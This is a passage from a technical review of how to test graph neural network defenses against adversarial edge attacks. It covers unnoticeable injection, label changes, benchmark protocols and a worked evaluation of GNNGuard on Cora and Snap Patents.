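An attack adapted to a filter might still stand out in some other way, so some researchers have limited attackers to changes that look natural. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) does this for injection attacks, in which the attacker connects new nodes to existing ones instead of rewiring the graph.

An injection attack that only maximises damage tends to make its targets much less like their neighbours, so defenses based on homophily detect it easily. The paper calls an attack "homophily unnoticeable" if it shifts the distribution of homophily over the nodes by no more than a chosen amount. Its own attack adds a softer version of this rule to the attacker's objective, giving up some damage to look more natural. The paper also suggests using homophily-based defenses to check whether an attack is noticeable.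 A high score for such a defense against unrestricted injection is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who accepts the restriction.

An attack can preserve homophily even when it isn't designed to. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested injection on two sets of graphs that record how news spreads among users. The attacker could add only real users from other graphs, and the attack didn't optimise their features. At budgets of 5% and 25%, no altered test graph fell below the lowest homophily in the training data, so an alarm set at that threshold would never have gone off. For most models, a larger budget even raised homophily. The models classified whole graphs rather than nodes, so the result only suggests that false neighbours may also look ordinary in node classification if an attacker can recruit or copy genuine users.

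Mujkanovic and colleagues limit only the number of changed edges. They argue that a natural degree distribution, the main extra condition in earlier work, is one arbitrary property among many and hardly weakens an attack. They also argue that a defender would need the clean graph, or some knowledge of what its singular values should be, to notice changes to the components with large singular values. Earlier papers had considered such changes noticeable. Extra conditions like these make sense in a test if the defender monitors the property; otherwise they only weaken the attack.

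### When a permitted change alters the true class

Robustness tests assume that a node's correct label stays the same, however many edges the attacker changes. With images, a small enough change leaves the subject recognisable, so the label still holds. In a graph, a few edges can be a node's whole neighbourhood, so changing them may also change its correct label.

Suppose a network has two equally large communities, no features, and links that are nine times as likely within a community as between communities. If a node has three links to community A, the odds that it belongs to A are $9^3$, or 729 to 1. After an attacker adds four links to community B, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of B. The best possible classifier would now predict B, and a test would count this as a successful attack.

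If added links change a model's prediction from A to B, whether B is wrong depends on what the label means. A paper about neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds four false citations to it. But if the label records which group a trader mostly deals with, and the added links are real transactions, the trader may have changed groups. If so, a model that still predicts A is wrong, even though the test counts it as robust.

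Lee and Park (2025) argue in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* that when a classifier is trained to keep its prediction on heavily altered neighbourhoods, some changes "drastically alter the nodes' semantics", and the original label is no longer useful for training. They say most such training therefore uses small perturbation budgets, which leaves the model exposed to larger attacks.

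Test results at large attack budgets also need to be interpreted with caution. At a budget of 200% of a node's degree, false neighbours can outnumber real ones by two to one. A defense that uses neighbours can hardly be expected to withstand that, while a features-only classifier is unaffected because it ignores edges. Results at budgets of half the target's degree or less are more informative, because the original neighbours remain in the majority.

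### What the 2026 benchmark found about test protocols

Two careful tests of the same defense can disagree even if neither uses an adaptive attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* traced some of the disagreement to the choice of targets. Many studies copy Nettack's mix of 40 confident, borderline and random targets, which Entezari and colleagues also used. The benchmark also includes the ten nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. Taking degree into account lowered the attacks' measured success by 9.8 points on average, by 15 points on Pubmed, and by 26 points for one attack on a GCN on Pubmed.

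Neither mix of targets is typical of a whole graph, and changing the mix changes the average even when the model stays the same. Separate results for each group are therefore more useful than the average. Small samples add uncertainty. With 40 targets and a true rate of 50%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 15 percentage points in either direction, or by about 7 with 180 targets.

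Most studies attack a model with fixed settings, but anyone deploying it would choose the settings by validation accuracy. In the benchmark's tests on undefended models, choosing them this way changed the attacks' success by between −16.4 and +19.1 points, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. The selected models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, while some were more robust on Pubmed.

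The benchmark selects settings on clean data, which shows how a model would do if its owner weren't thinking about attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned for robustness, which shows the best a defense can do. This difference alone is reason enough to expect different results from the two studies.

The benchmark's most interesting result involves its simple baseline of semi-random edges. Against undefended models on homophilous graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks. Against GNNGuard, its disadvantage nearly vanished. These are the shares of targets misclassified in percent, with one edge changed after training:

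| | GCN, baseline | GCN, best optimised attack | GNNGuard, baseline | GNNGuard, best optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2 | 32.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Citeseer | 15.2 | 34.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Pubmed | 10.9 | 35.9 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

The standard deviations for GNNGuard are mostly between 2 and 5 points, so the baseline's lead on Pubmed may be chance. But against GRAND, the baseline was the strongest attack in 26 of 30 tests. According to the benchmark, defenses assume the kind of edges that optimised attacks produce, and the baseline's edges don't fit that pattern. If so, a low success rate for Nettack against a defended model is better evidence that Nettack is weak than that the defense is robust. Resisting an attack that barely beats semi-random edges is not enough to support a claim of robustness.

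For evasion tests, Lee and Park also remove validation and test nodes from the graph during training. Otherwise, a defense could do well just by remembering the test nodes and their clean edges. In the extreme case, it could store the clean graph and restore it after every attack. Removing the nodes is the right setup if new nodes arrive after deployment. If the owner has a trusted copy of the graph, though, restoring it is a good defense.

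### Typical attackers and worst cases

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* excludes attacks built specifically to circumvent a defense because it aims to study practical conditions, in which attackers and defenders don't know each other's models or strategies. However, it did run one gradient-based attack, PR-BCD, directly against the defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those of the transferred version.

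That finding doesn't show that adaptive attacks add little. Some steps in these defenses, such as a hard cut-off, give a gradient-based attack no useful signal, so the attack may be weak unless it is adapted to the defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn about this, and the large drops they reported came from attacks tailored to each defense.

The practical argument still has some merit. Few real attackers know a model's weights or the labels of all nodes, and a company that wants protection from spammers using ready-made tools can learn something from transfer attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues also accept that transfer attacks are relevant to security. But an attacker without full knowledge can still guess that a defense removes dissimilar neighbours, since that is the best-known idea in the field. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to build a first working attack on GCN-Jaccard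 and about three days for one on GCN-SVD, so a defense that relies on nobody making that effort offers little security against a determined attacker.

The two kinds of test measure different things, and the worst case is the safer basis for a claim of robustness. A failed adaptive attack does not prove that a defense is robust, since only a certificate, such as one from randomised smoothing, can guarantee that.

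### A test procedure, worked on two graphs

The steps below begin with the checks that take the least work, because some of them can make the more demanding ones unnecessary. The example is GNNGuard on Cora and on the sample of Snap Patents. The figures come from Zhu and colleagues unless another source is named. Steps 1 to 3 should use a trusted copy of the graph if one exists.

1. **Measure the assumption.** Cora's homophily ratio of 0.804 is far above its chance level of 0.14, while the 0.134 of the Snap Patents sample is below its chance level of 0.20. For GNNGuard, the tester also needs the feature similarity of linked nodes, and for a low-rank defense the captured share.

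2. **Compare a tuned GCN with a features-only classifier on the clean graph.** On Cora, the GCN scores 83.1% and the features-only model 64.6%, which leaves 18.5 points to protect. On Snap Patents, the gap is less than half a point. It is worth trying a model better suited to unlike neighbours, but APPNP, the best of those in the smoothing test, reached only 27.5%. For most purposes the test can end here, with the features-only model as the choice.

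3. **Count the clean edges that the defense removes, and the accuracy that this costs.** On Cora, going by the figures from Li and colleagues, even a mild Jaccard filter removes about 11% of the edges, and GNNGuard lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points. On Snap Patents, a filter that removed every edge between different classes would delete 87% of the graph. The tester should also count the nodes that lose all their neighbours.

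4. **Run transfer attacks, both targeted and global, along with a simple baseline.** The table shows accuracy in percent after poisoning. Nettack could make as many changes as each target had neighbours, and Metattack had a 20% budget.

| | GCN | GNNGuard | Features-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack targets | 18.3 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Cora, test set after Metattack | 32.0 | 74.2 | 64.6 |
| Snap Patents, Nettack targets | 2.2 | 9.4 | 30.0 |

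On Cora, GNNGuard already scores lower than the features-only model under Nettack, so an adaptive version of that attack is unnecessary. Under Metattack, it scores almost 10 points higher than the features-only model, so a harder test is needed. On Snap Patents, it scores lower than the features-only model by more than 20 points under Nettack and by at least 1 point under Metattack, which confirms the decision in step 2.

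5. **Run an adaptive attack on whatever has survived.** For GNNGuard on Cora, that means the global case. The question is whether the lead of almost 10 points remains once the attacker chooses edges that GNNGuard keeps. The tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues make a large reduction likely, since all seven defenses lost much of their reported advantage. The tester can start with their published graphs and should attack the tuned GCN equally hard. If the adaptive attack does less damage than a transferred one, the attack is faulty and the result doesn't count in the defense's favour.

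6. **Report the results by node degree, and say how the budget was set.** With a fixed number of changed edges, the 2026 benchmark found that strong attacks on undefended models misclassified 88% of Cora targets with one neighbour, 61% of those with five and 18% of those with fifteen. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such difference when the budget was proportional to degree. These results agree, because a node with more neighbours takes more edges to outvote. An owner who expects each attacker to create only a few links should use the fixed budget, and should look mainly at the nodes with few neighbours. Few of Cora's papers are well connected, so a good result for those alone would apply to very little of the graph.
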